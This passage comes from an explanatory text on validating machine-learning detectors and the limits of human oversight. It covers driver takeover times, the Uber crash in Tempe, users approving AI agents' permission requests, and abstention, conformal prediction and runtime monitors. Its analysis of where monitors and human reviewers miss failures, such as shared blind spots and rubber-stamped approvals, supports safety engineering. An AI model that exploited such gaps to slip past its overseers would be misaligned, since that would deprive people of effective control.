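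The National Academies recommend that a separate data management team collect the test data. One of their examples shows why separate testers also need separate pictures. A system meant to tell bears from dogs turned out to be relying on snow in the background. If its developers had set aside a tenth of their photographs for testing, most of the bears in those photographs would also have been standing in snow, and the system would have scored well. A team that collected its own pictures would have been much more likely to find a bear on grass. The National Academies also recommend altering the backgrounds of test images, which would have exposed this shortcut without any new photographs.

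Testers also need a system that stays the same while they test it. In HIL-SERL the policy changes throughout training, so a success rate from that period is an average over many earlier policies, not a measurement of the final one. Physical Intelligence's method collects data in batches and updates the policy between batches. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this allows independent validation after each update.

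Repeated testing can, however, make a policy look better than it is. Suppose developers produce 20 versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 90 per cent, run 100 trials on each and keep the best. That version will typically have scored about 95 successes, purely by luck. If the testers run another 100 trials on it, they should expect about 90.

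## Why a person cannot check every decision in real time

After release, the expert's only remaining job is live supervision. Nobody can check every output of a detector that makes 36,000 decisions an hour, because people react too slowly, can't get through that many outputs, and lose concentration. These limits need different remedies. Hiring more supervisors lets them check more outputs but doesn't make anyone react faster, and a longer deadline doesn't keep a bored supervisor alert.

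### Speed: how long a takeover takes

A correction only helps if it takes effect before the deadline:

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{understand}}+t_{\text{act}}+t_{\text{machine}}\le t_{\text{deadline}}$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, when a woman steps into the road 30 metres ahead and the detector misses her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. The driver therefore has 16 metres, or just under 1.2 seconds, to notice her, realise that the car isn't slowing down and press the brake.

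Researchers usually measure the three human terms together as the takeover time, which runs from a warning or a visible hazard to the driver's first action. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean times in those studies averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A newer review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), includes 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds.

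| Drivers | Mean takeover time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Four manufacturers' reports, real cars | 1.14 s | 16 m |
| Experiments, high urgency | 2.25 s | 31 m |
| Experiments, all conditions | 2.72 s | 38 m |
| Experiments, holding a device | 3.61 s | 50 m |

A driver who reacted in the manufacturers' average time would stop about 40 centimetres short of the woman, but one who took the average time from experiments on urgent situations would hit her before touching the brake.

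The gap between 1.14 and 2.25 seconds is probably due largely to who was driving. Manufacturers' test drivers watch the road and expect the system to fail, whereas many participants in the experiments were reading or watching a film. Nearly all the experiments also took place in simulators, where a slow reaction can't hurt anyone. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, so an average that includes relaxed situations understates how fast people can react, and the figure for urgent situations is a better guide.

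Other features of these studies make drivers look faster than they would be on an ordinary trip. Participants took back control about a second sooner the second time than the first, and most of the studies tested people more than once. The averages exclude anyone who didn't respond at all. They also don't show how long the slowest drivers took, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, one driver in 20 would take more than 7.8 seconds, during which the car would travel 108 metres.

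Liang and colleagues conclude that warning the driver earlier helps up to a point, after which results get worse, partly because drivers may take a very early request to take over for a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need to take over and adding a buffer. This could work well for a foreseeable limit, such as the end of a mapped area, but it would not help with the woman in the road, because a detector that has missed her will not trigger a warning.

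The danger can continue after the driver presses the pedal. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. The data include only takeovers that happened, so they can't show how often a driver should have taken over and didn't.

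### Volume: 379 people for one car

Even the fastest of the 520 averages, 0.69 seconds, is nearly seven frames long, so a supervisor could not approve each frame before the next one arrived. A team could divide the frames among its members, but the fastest labelling method in the KITTI study took 37.87 seconds of labour per box. At 10 frames a second, with one box in each frame, a single car would keep about 379 people busy (10 × 37.87). A fleet of 1,000 cars would need about 379,000 people on duty, not counting breaks.

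Their answers would also come too late. Even if the 11 people who answer for each box started at once, they would need about 3.4 seconds, and the car would travel 48 metres in that time.

Selective review makes the volume manageable. If the detector refers only one frame in 1,000 to a person, it makes 36 referrals an hour, which take about 23 minutes to review at 37.87 seconds each. But a reviewer also has to be free when a referral arrives. A reviewer who serves two such cars is busy for about 45 minutes of every hour. If referrals arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes before the reviewer looks at the frame. Keeping the wait short requires reviewers to be idle most of the time, which is expensive and bad for their attention. Companies that use remote assistance therefore need a car that can wait safely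 for an answer.

### Attention: watching for something that hardly ever happens

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps, and they had to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

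People also monitor an automated system less carefully because it usually works, a problem known as complacency. In their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not cure it. Giving the operator manual control from time to time does help, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this effect in a computer simulation of human attention. A driver can take the wheel for ten minutes in every hour, but a person checking camera frames for a driverless car has no comparable task to take over.

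People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when searching is their only task. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual explanation, which is that people who seldom find a target give up each search sooner and want more evidence before they report one.

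Fleck and Mitroff (2007) were more optimistic in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, arguing that people in such experiments often answer "no" too quickly, out of habit, and know at once that they were wrong. When volunteers could correct their previous answer, they missed far fewer targets. This is a good argument for an "undo" button in baggage screening, but a driver who decides too quickly that the road is clear may have no time to correct the mistake.

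The effect seems much stronger for extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile phone game in which players inspect luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

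These figures suggest that making a detector much more accurate may hardly reduce the number of failures that get past its human supervisor. Suppose a detector fails on 1 per cent of cases and the supervisor catches 92 per cent of the failures. In 10,000 cases there are 100 failures, and eight get through. If the developers then cut the detector's failure rate to 0.1 per cent, but the supervisor's catch rate drops to 27 per cent, there are ten failures and about seven get through.

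The catch rates come from a game, so rates in real use will be different, and a detector's failures may be easier or harder to spot than a picture of a hidden weapon. But the direction of the effect is well established, so developers can't multiply the detector's failure rate by a supervisor's miss rate from a trial in which failures were common. They would have to measure the miss rate at the frequency of failure expected in use, which takes a very long trial if failures are rare.

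### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a detailed timeline from the car's records. The timeline refers several times to lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

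| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, from radar | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, from lidar | Treated it as stationary and out of the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, by turns | Predicted that it would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Predicted the same |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
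| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second, without an alert |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object as she steadily crossed the road.

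Uber's engineers introduced the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the most they allowed the system. During that second, the software was to check the hazard and the operator was to take over if it was real. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision afterwards, the system would slow the car only gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

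The design therefore relied on the operator to respond to the emergency but did not alert her to it. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Police tests at the site measured an average braking deceleration of 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, the car would have needed nearly 21 metres to stop. If the operator had learned of the danger when the software detected it, she would have had less than a tenth of a second to react.

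The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and start to respond. That range overlaps with the measured takeover times, so a watchful operator would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she kept the phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after.

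The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Watching a television show is more deliberate than drifting off during a dull task, so the crash is an imperfect example of the vigilance decrement. Still, she probably would not have watched it if the car had needed her help every few minutes.

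Uber had also weakened the supervision. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the remaining operator also had to record events on a tablet. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators again, and a new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes address operators who look away from the road, but they don't help an operator who is looking and no longer expects to find anything.

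### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking an action that could do harm. Unlike a car, an agent can wait for an answer, so the user doesn't have to decide quickly. But a long task can produce dozens of requests, nearly all for harmless actions, which makes it hard to pay attention to each one.

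The AI company Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that the users are careless, because a careful user would approve 93 per cent if that share of the requests were reasonable. The approval rate also doesn't show how many harmful requests users refuse. If 1,000 requests include five harmful ones, a user who refuses 70 may have refused all five or none of them. Users who refused 7 per cent of requests at random would stop only 7 per cent of the harmful actions on average. To validate this kind of supervision, a developer needs to know the share of harmful requests that users refuse, which it could measure by planting harmful requests among the real ones.

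Users also tend to stop answering requests one by one. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of a person's attention, but speed becomes a limit again, because a user can only interrupt a harmful command before it has finished.

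*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, does not give automatic credit for approval steps. It asks developers to assess the risk of a use before counting any controls, based on how independently the agent acts, whether people can reverse its actions, how transparent it is and how it could affect patients. Human review is then one control among several, and developers have to validate it as part of the workflow. This seems right, because an approval button shows only that a person had the chance to refuse, but few developers appear to have validated human review in this way.

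### Mammograms, where the expert has time

Breast screening has the same problem of rare targets, but the expert's decision can wait for days. Fewer than one mammogram in 100 shows a cancer, and Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* estimates that screening misses around 20 or 30 per cent of cancers, perhaps half of them because cancers are so rare. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every image, and there is time to discuss doubtful cases.

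The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could direct this effort better. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images, but radiologists decided which women to call back.

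Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main outcome, the number of interval cancers, in *The Lancet* in 2026. Interval cancers are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. They include cancers that the radiologists missed and some that grew later.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
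| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This supports the claim that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than the trial's limit of 20 per cent, but not that it prevented interval cancers. The 44 per cent cut in readings and the extra cancers found at screening are much clearer results. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a negative result, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

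This is strong evidence for one way of combining people and machines. The researchers tested the whole arrangement on ordinary patients, with cancers at their natural frequency, and waited to see who became ill. The risk score may also have reduced the rare-target problem, because a radiologist who opens an examination with a score of 10 is much more likely than usual to find a cancer, but the trial did not test this separately. The trial used a single AI program in one region of Sweden, so a hospital with different equipment or less experienced radiologists might get different results.

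The conditions that made human review work in radiology do not exist in a moving car. At least one radiologist read every image before anyone acted on it, and the AI group still needed more than 61,000 readings. At 36,000 decisions an hour, the pedestrian detector would make that many decisions in an hour and 42 minutes.

### Human oversight as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before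 anyone acts on it.

The duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Ben Green had already criticised this kind of requirement in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect, so Green argues that the policies give false reassurance. They allow agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and then blame front-line workers for missing the errors. Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would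 have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review the decision.

Later writers have mostly accepted the evidence but looked for ways to make human oversight work. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight can work if the person has enough power to change the outcome, enough access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. The operator in Tempe had the first, since she could steer and brake, but the system withheld its alert and she was watching television. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, would design institutions on the assumption that some overseers will be incompetent or badly motivated, with safeguards such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give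 reasons. These safeguards take time, so they suit a welfare office much better than a car.

Article 14 partly meets Green's criticism, because it requires effective oversight and names automation bias. But awareness of the bias is a weak defence, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it. The article also doesn't require a trial showing that overseers catch errors when errors are as frequent as in real use. Green's proposal is stricter and fits the evidence better. The developers of a mammography program could satisfy it with a trial like MASAI. Uber could not have satisfied it in 2018, because comparing published takeover times with the one-second suppression would have shown that the operator could not do what the design required of her.

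## Abstention, monitors and fallback when no person is present

A driverless car has no supervisor to catch its detector's mistakes. Developers can let the detector withhold an answer when its confidence is low, add automatic checks that reject suspicious outputs, or have a simpler program take over and slow or stop the car. Once the car has stopped, there may be time to ask a person. These measures can prevent some errors from causing harm, but developers usually need more human labels to find out how many.

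### Declining to answer

A detector usually reports a probability along with its answer, so the simplest safeguard is to act only on confident answers. The engineer C. K. Chow published the standard rule for this in 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining to answer costs t. If the detector gives its best answer a probability of c, acting on that answer has an expected cost of 1 − c. Declining is therefore cheaper whenever

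$$1-c>t$$

With t at 0.1, the detector should decline whenever its confidence is below 90 per cent.

A car needs an abstention rule with unequal losses, because failing to brake for a pedestrian is far worse than braking for nobody. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for failing to brake for a pedestrian, 1 for braking hard needlessly, and 0.1 for slowing down to get a better view. If q is the probability that there is a pedestrian, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000q and braking hard has an expected loss of 1 − q. Driving on has the lowest expected loss only when q is below 0.0001, and braking hard only when q is above 0.9. Between those values, the car should slow down.

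These thresholds work only if the probabilities are accurate. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the frames to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent contain a pedestrian. Somebody has to label frames to check this. The National Academies report that calibration takes comparatively little data, provided the data closely match real use. This is plausible for mid-range probabilities, but less so for the low ones at which the car would drive on. By the 3/p rule, somebody would have to label about 30,000 frames with a reported probability of 0.0001, and find no pedestrians in any of them, to show that such frames contain pedestrians no more often than reported.

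Declining more often lowers the error rate on the remaining answers, but each further reduction requires declining more frames. The detector in the active-learning example was wrong on about 0.7 per cent of all frames, but only 0.1 per cent of those it was confident about. Declining the doubtful 2 per cent would therefore lower its error rate to 0.1 per cent and leave 720 frames an hour unanswered. To lower it further, the developers would have to decline frames on which the detector is nearly always right. If its probabilities are accurate, frames just below a confidence of 99.9 per cent contain about one error in 1,000, so removing one more error means declining about 1,000 more frames.

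A mammography program can leave a doubtful image for a radiologist, but a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between frames and has no time to refer one to a person. Declining to answer is therefore useful only if the car then does something sensible. The National Academies recommend combining cautious actions with more sensing. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down as it approaches, which gives the system a better view. At night it could also turn up its headlights. This handles doubt about a distant object well, but it does not help when the detector confidently misses a pedestrian.

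### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule depends on the detector's probabilities being accurate. Conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee even when they are not. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and uses labelled cases to work out how generous the set has to be. With 999 labelled frames and an error target of 1 per cent, it works like this:

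1. People label 999 frames that the developers did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each frame, a program subtracts the probability that the detector gave to the recorded label from 1. The result is near 0 if the detector was confident and right, and near 1 if it was confident and wrong.
3. The program sorts the 999 scores and takes the 990th smallest as the threshold, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. Suppose this score is 0.97.
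4. For each new frame, the program scores both possible answers in the same way and keeps every answer that scores 0.97 or less. In other words, it keeps any answer with a probability of at least 3 per cent.

If the detector gives a new frame a 40 per cent chance of containing a pedestrian, the set contains both answers and the car should treat the frame as doubtful. If the chance is 1 per cent, the set contains only "no pedestrian".

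The set is guaranteed to include the correct label at least 99 per cent of the time if the new frame comes from the same source as the calibration frames. When the new frame's score for its correct label is ranked with the 999 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 99 per cent chance of falling in the first 990. This argument makes no assumption about how the detector works, so it also holds for a bad detector, which will produce more sets containing both answers.

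However, 99 per cent is an average over all frames and all possible sets of calibration cases. For any one set of 999, the true error rate will usually be between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. Averaging over frames is a bigger problem, because if only 1 per cent of frames contain a pedestrian, a program that always answered "no pedestrian" would meet the target. Developers can fix this by calibrating on 999 frames that all contain pedestrians, so that the guarantee applies to pedestrians as a group. But the guarantee would still be an average over pedestrians, and the errors could all fall on children or wheelchair users.

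The error rate on the frames where the car acts can be higher than the 1 per cent for all frames. Suppose 80 per cent of frames produce a set with both answers. Those sets always include the correct one, so all the errors are in the other 20 per cent, where the program gives a single answer and is wrong up to 5 per cent of the time. Developers who want to control the error rate on single answers have to measure it separately.

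New cases also have to resemble the calibration cases. If people labelled 999 daytime frames, the guarantee doesn't cover driving at night, and if those frames came from ten video clips, it doesn't cover frames from an eleventh. The method treats the recorded labels as correct, so if the labellers skipped wheelchair users, the guarantee is only that the set will usually include their incorrect label.

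Conformal prediction needs more labelled cases to meet a stricter error target. With n calibration cases, it can't rule out any answers if the target is below 1/(n + 1), so a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labelled cases. The method makes good use of a modest number of labels, but that many can't establish very high reliability.

### Checking for unfamiliar conditions

Conformal prediction and calibration both depend on new frames resembling the labelled ones, so designers add monitors that check whether they do. An operating-domain monitor checks whether the car is in the conditions it was designed for. In an example from the National Academies, a system designed for freeway driving in daylight and good weather might use satellite positioning to check that the car is on a freeway, and a camera to measure the light and look for fog or rain. A novelty monitor looks for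 unfamiliar things within those conditions, such as a new type of vehicle on an ordinary road.

To train an operating-domain monitor, developers collect examples of every way they can think of that the car could leave its domain, then fit a classifier to separate inside from outside. People have to label the examples, including deciding how thick a mist must be to count as fog. The developers also have to choose a threshold that catches practically every departure without raising too many false alarms. A monitor that uses a learned component to recognise fog will sometimes fail for the same reasons as the detector.

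A novelty monitor usually works with the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image on the way to its answer. The monitor compares this list with those of the training images and raises an alarm if it is far from all of them. This can fail because a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. Suppose that every pedestrian in the training data is upright, and that the network has learned to recognise pedestrians by their tall, narrow shape. A man lying in the road may then produce much the same numbers as training images of wet tarmac, so the monitor would raise no alarm even though he is unlike any pedestrian in the training data.

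Novelty monitors are also hard to evaluate. The National Academies point out that collecting novel examples is paradoxical, because developers who find an unfamiliar object will usually want to train the detector on it, and then it is no longer novel. Testers can hold back some kinds of object from training and count how many of them the monitor detects. They can also vary the number of known novelties used in training, plot how the monitor improves, and extrapolate. But the resulting error rate applies to future novelties only if the held-back objects are typical of those the car will meet. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

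That conclusion limits what a safety case can claim for these monitors. Labels can show that a monitor recognises fog, snow and 20 types of vehicle that the detector has never processed, but not that it will recognise the next unfamiliar thing, which is the monitor's purpose. The problem is less severe for operating-domain monitors, because people can list many of the ways a car might leave its domain, and a second team can draw up its own list independently.

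Some checks need no labels. Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* describes short rules that an expert writes about a network's outputs. One rule detects flickering, where a box appears around a car, disappears and comes back within about ten frames. Since cars don't vanish, the network almost certainly missed the car in between. The rule can then trigger a corrective action, such as returning control to a person. Rules like this need few resources and are easy to understand, but they only catch inconsistency. The flickering rule responds only when the box comes back, by which time the network has detected the car again, and it doesn't flag a pedestrian whom the network misses in every frame.

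### How much a monitor adds

Whatever kind of check a monitor makes, the same formula gives the rate of failures that get past it. If the detector fails with probability p, and the monitor misses a share m of those failures, the rate of undetected failures is

$$p_{\text{undetected}}=p\times m$$

If a detector is wrong on 0.1 per cent of frames and a monitor misses 10 per cent of those errors, errors go undetected on 0.01 per cent of frames. At 36,000 frames an hour, the monitor reduces the number of undetected errors from 36 to 3.6 an hour.

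The rate m must refer to this detector's failures. Suppose the monitor misses 10 per cent of errors in general, but half of the detector's errors involve people in dark clothes at night, and the monitor misses 90 per cent of those. Then m is 50 per cent, and the rate of undetected failures is 0.05 per cent, or 18 an hour. If the detector and monitor learned from the same images with the same labels, they are quite likely to share a blind spot like this.

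Monitors also reject correct outputs. At 36,000 decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means 36 needless interventions, or one every 100 seconds. Passengers would not put up with a car that braked hard that often, and drivers behind it might run into it. Designers can require an alarm to last for several frames before the car reacts. Waiting for three more frames delays the reaction by 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres, and it doesn't help with false alarms that persist. It is often better to make the response milder, since a car can ease off the accelerator far more often than it can brake hard.

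A monitor may make a car much safer without reducing the number of labels needed to prove it. If the detector fails on 0.1 per cent of frames and the monitor misses 10 per cent of those failures, failures that the monitor misses occur on 0.01 per cent of frames. To support that figure, testers have to measure the monitor's miss rate, m. By the failure-free formula, showing with 95 per cent confidence that m is no more than 10 per cent takes at least 29 failures, all caught by the monitor. Finding that many takes about 29,000 labelled frames. Testing the detector and monitor together would take about 30,000 and support the 0.01 per cent claim directly. Testers can find failures faster on rainy nights, but the monitor's miss rate on those failures may not apply to failures on a sunny afternoon. To save labels, engineers need some other way of knowing what the monitor will catch, such as a mathematical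 proof.

### Two networks that disagree

A second network can serve as the monitor. In *Arguing Machines* (2019), Fridman, Ding and colleagues trained a second system to do the same task as the first and called in a person whenever the two disagreed. This works even if the first system is a sealed commercial product that outputs only its answers.

Fridman and colleagues first tried the idea on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with two well-known networks. The networks gave different first answers for 11,645 images, or 23.3 per cent. Fridman and colleagues calculated what the error rate would be if a person labelled all of these images correctly, but they didn't ask anyone to label them.

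| Arrangement | Images with a wrong first answer |
|---|---|
| First network (ResNet-50) alone | 25.2% |
| Second network (VGG-16) alone | 29.0% |
| The two networks' outputs combined automatically | 24.4% |
| A person checks 23.3% of images, chosen at random | 19.3% |
| A person checks the 23.3% on which the networks disagree | 10.7% |

Choosing images to check by disagreement works much better than choosing them at random. But the two networks agreed on a wrong answer for 10.7 per cent of the images, so checking only disagreements would have missed more than 40 per cent of the first network's errors. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 7.3 per cent of the images (0.252 × 0.290), and they would often have given different wrong answers. Some of the 10.7 per cent may be cases where both networks were right and ImageNet's label was wrong. Even so, the two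 networks, which had learned from the same images, seem to share blind spots.

The second experiment used Tesla's Autopilot, which at that time steered the car while the driver supervised. Fridman and colleagues trained a network on video from 420 hours of Autopilot driving, then compared its steering angle with Autopilot's 30 times a second. They raised an alarm when the differences over one second added up to more than a threshold, equivalent to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees. For any one second of driving, the alarm predicted with 90.4 per cent accuracy whether Autopilot would disengage in the next five seconds, either because the driver took over or because the system switched itself off.

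That accuracy comes from a test with equal numbers of moments from disengagement periods and ordinary driving, but disengagements are much rarer on the road. Fridman and colleagues counted six seconds for each of the 6,500 disengagements in the data, which comes to about 2.6 per cent of the 420 hours. If the alarm is wrong 9.6 per cent of the time in both kinds of driving, about four in five alarms would be false. The researchers also installed the system in a car, where it displayed a warning within 200 milliseconds and seemed to help the driver during one rush hour.

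Disagreement is therefore useful for finding difficult cases but hard to use as a live safeguard. At the rate in the ImageNet test, the pedestrian detector would refer about 8,400 frames an hour. A driverless car can't send those to anyone. If the two networks disagree about a pedestrian, the car needs a way to act safely without knowing which is right.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers who don't trust a complicated controller can pair it with a simple one that they do trust. *Certified Control* describes this design, called the Simplex architecture, before proposing an alternative. The complicated controller, which can use a neural network, normally runs the system. The simple one uses conservative methods that engineers can verify. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, in which a secondary controller based on the 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within limits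 that its engineers already understood.

Designers first define the safe states, such as all those in which the car has not hit anything. Within these they mark out a smaller recovery region, which contains the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The system switches to the simple controller when it reaches the edge of the recovery region. For a car approaching an obstacle, the edge is the distance it needs to stop:

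$$d=v\,t_{\text{react}}+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here v is the speed, t_react is the time the system takes to start braking, and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, d is about 17 metres. At 100 km/h it is about 61 metres. In the earlier example, where a woman steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, a system that switches in time will stop the car about 13 metres short of her.

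A fallback is useless if the system switches to it too late. When the software in Uber's test car in Tempe detected an emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed, so it was already outside the recovery region. A safe state also has to exist. Stopping is usually safe enough for a car on a city street, but a car on a motorway may have to reach the hard shoulder first, and an aircraft can't stop at all.

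Simplex solves the problem of a faulty controller, but for a driverless car the bigger problem is perception. The formula for d is useless if the system hasn't detected the woman. Chow and colleagues point out that in the usual form of Simplex, both controllers depend on the same interpretation of the sensor data, so if the detector misses her, both will act on the same error.

They argue that giving the simple controller its own simple perception can't work. A monitor should be small enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions, and they believe a conventional monitor can't do all three. For example, automatic emergency braking that uses radar can be fairly simple, but it may brake too late to avoid a crash. A monitor that uses all the car's sensors to locate every pedestrian could brake in time, but would be too complicated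 to verify.

Their alternative, certified control, requires the main controller to submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains the action, a selection of sensor readings and, if necessary, an explanation of what the readings show. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can't forge them. A small monitor checks the certificate against rules that engineers have justified in advance, and blocks the action if the evidence doesn't satisfy them. The method exploits the fact that checking a proof is often much easier than finding one.

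A certificate for driving straight ahead, for example, uses lidar readings, each of which shows a clear line from the sensor to the point where the laser light was reflected. The controller selects readings that cover the whole lane ahead, and the monitor checks that they lie beyond the stopping distance and that the gaps between them are small. In snow, some of the light bounces off snowflakes. The controller has the difficult task of identifying those readings and leaving them out, but the monitor only has to check whether the remaining readings are dense enough.

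Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the road was clear. The researchers then altered the controller so that it misclassified thin obstacles, in the form of plastic cables, as snow. The controller left out the readings from the cables, which made a gap in the certificate, so the monitor blocked the car. The monitor took 82 lines of code, and the controller's part took 2,231.

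The size of the permitted gap determines what the monitor can rule out. In one setting, the gap was 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles an hour, so the monitor could rule out a car but not a motorcycle or a pedestrian. The gap shrinks in proportion to distance, so at 17 metres it would be about 16 centimetres and hardly anyone could fit through it. Certified control therefore looks more practical at city speeds than at motorway speeds, unless the lidar is denser.

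This works without a labeller having to say what a pedestrian is, because the certificate shows that nothing of a certain size is in the way. Answering this easier question avoids the oracle problem but gives the car less information. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, so the car will stop for both. It also gives no warning that a child on the pavement is about to run out.

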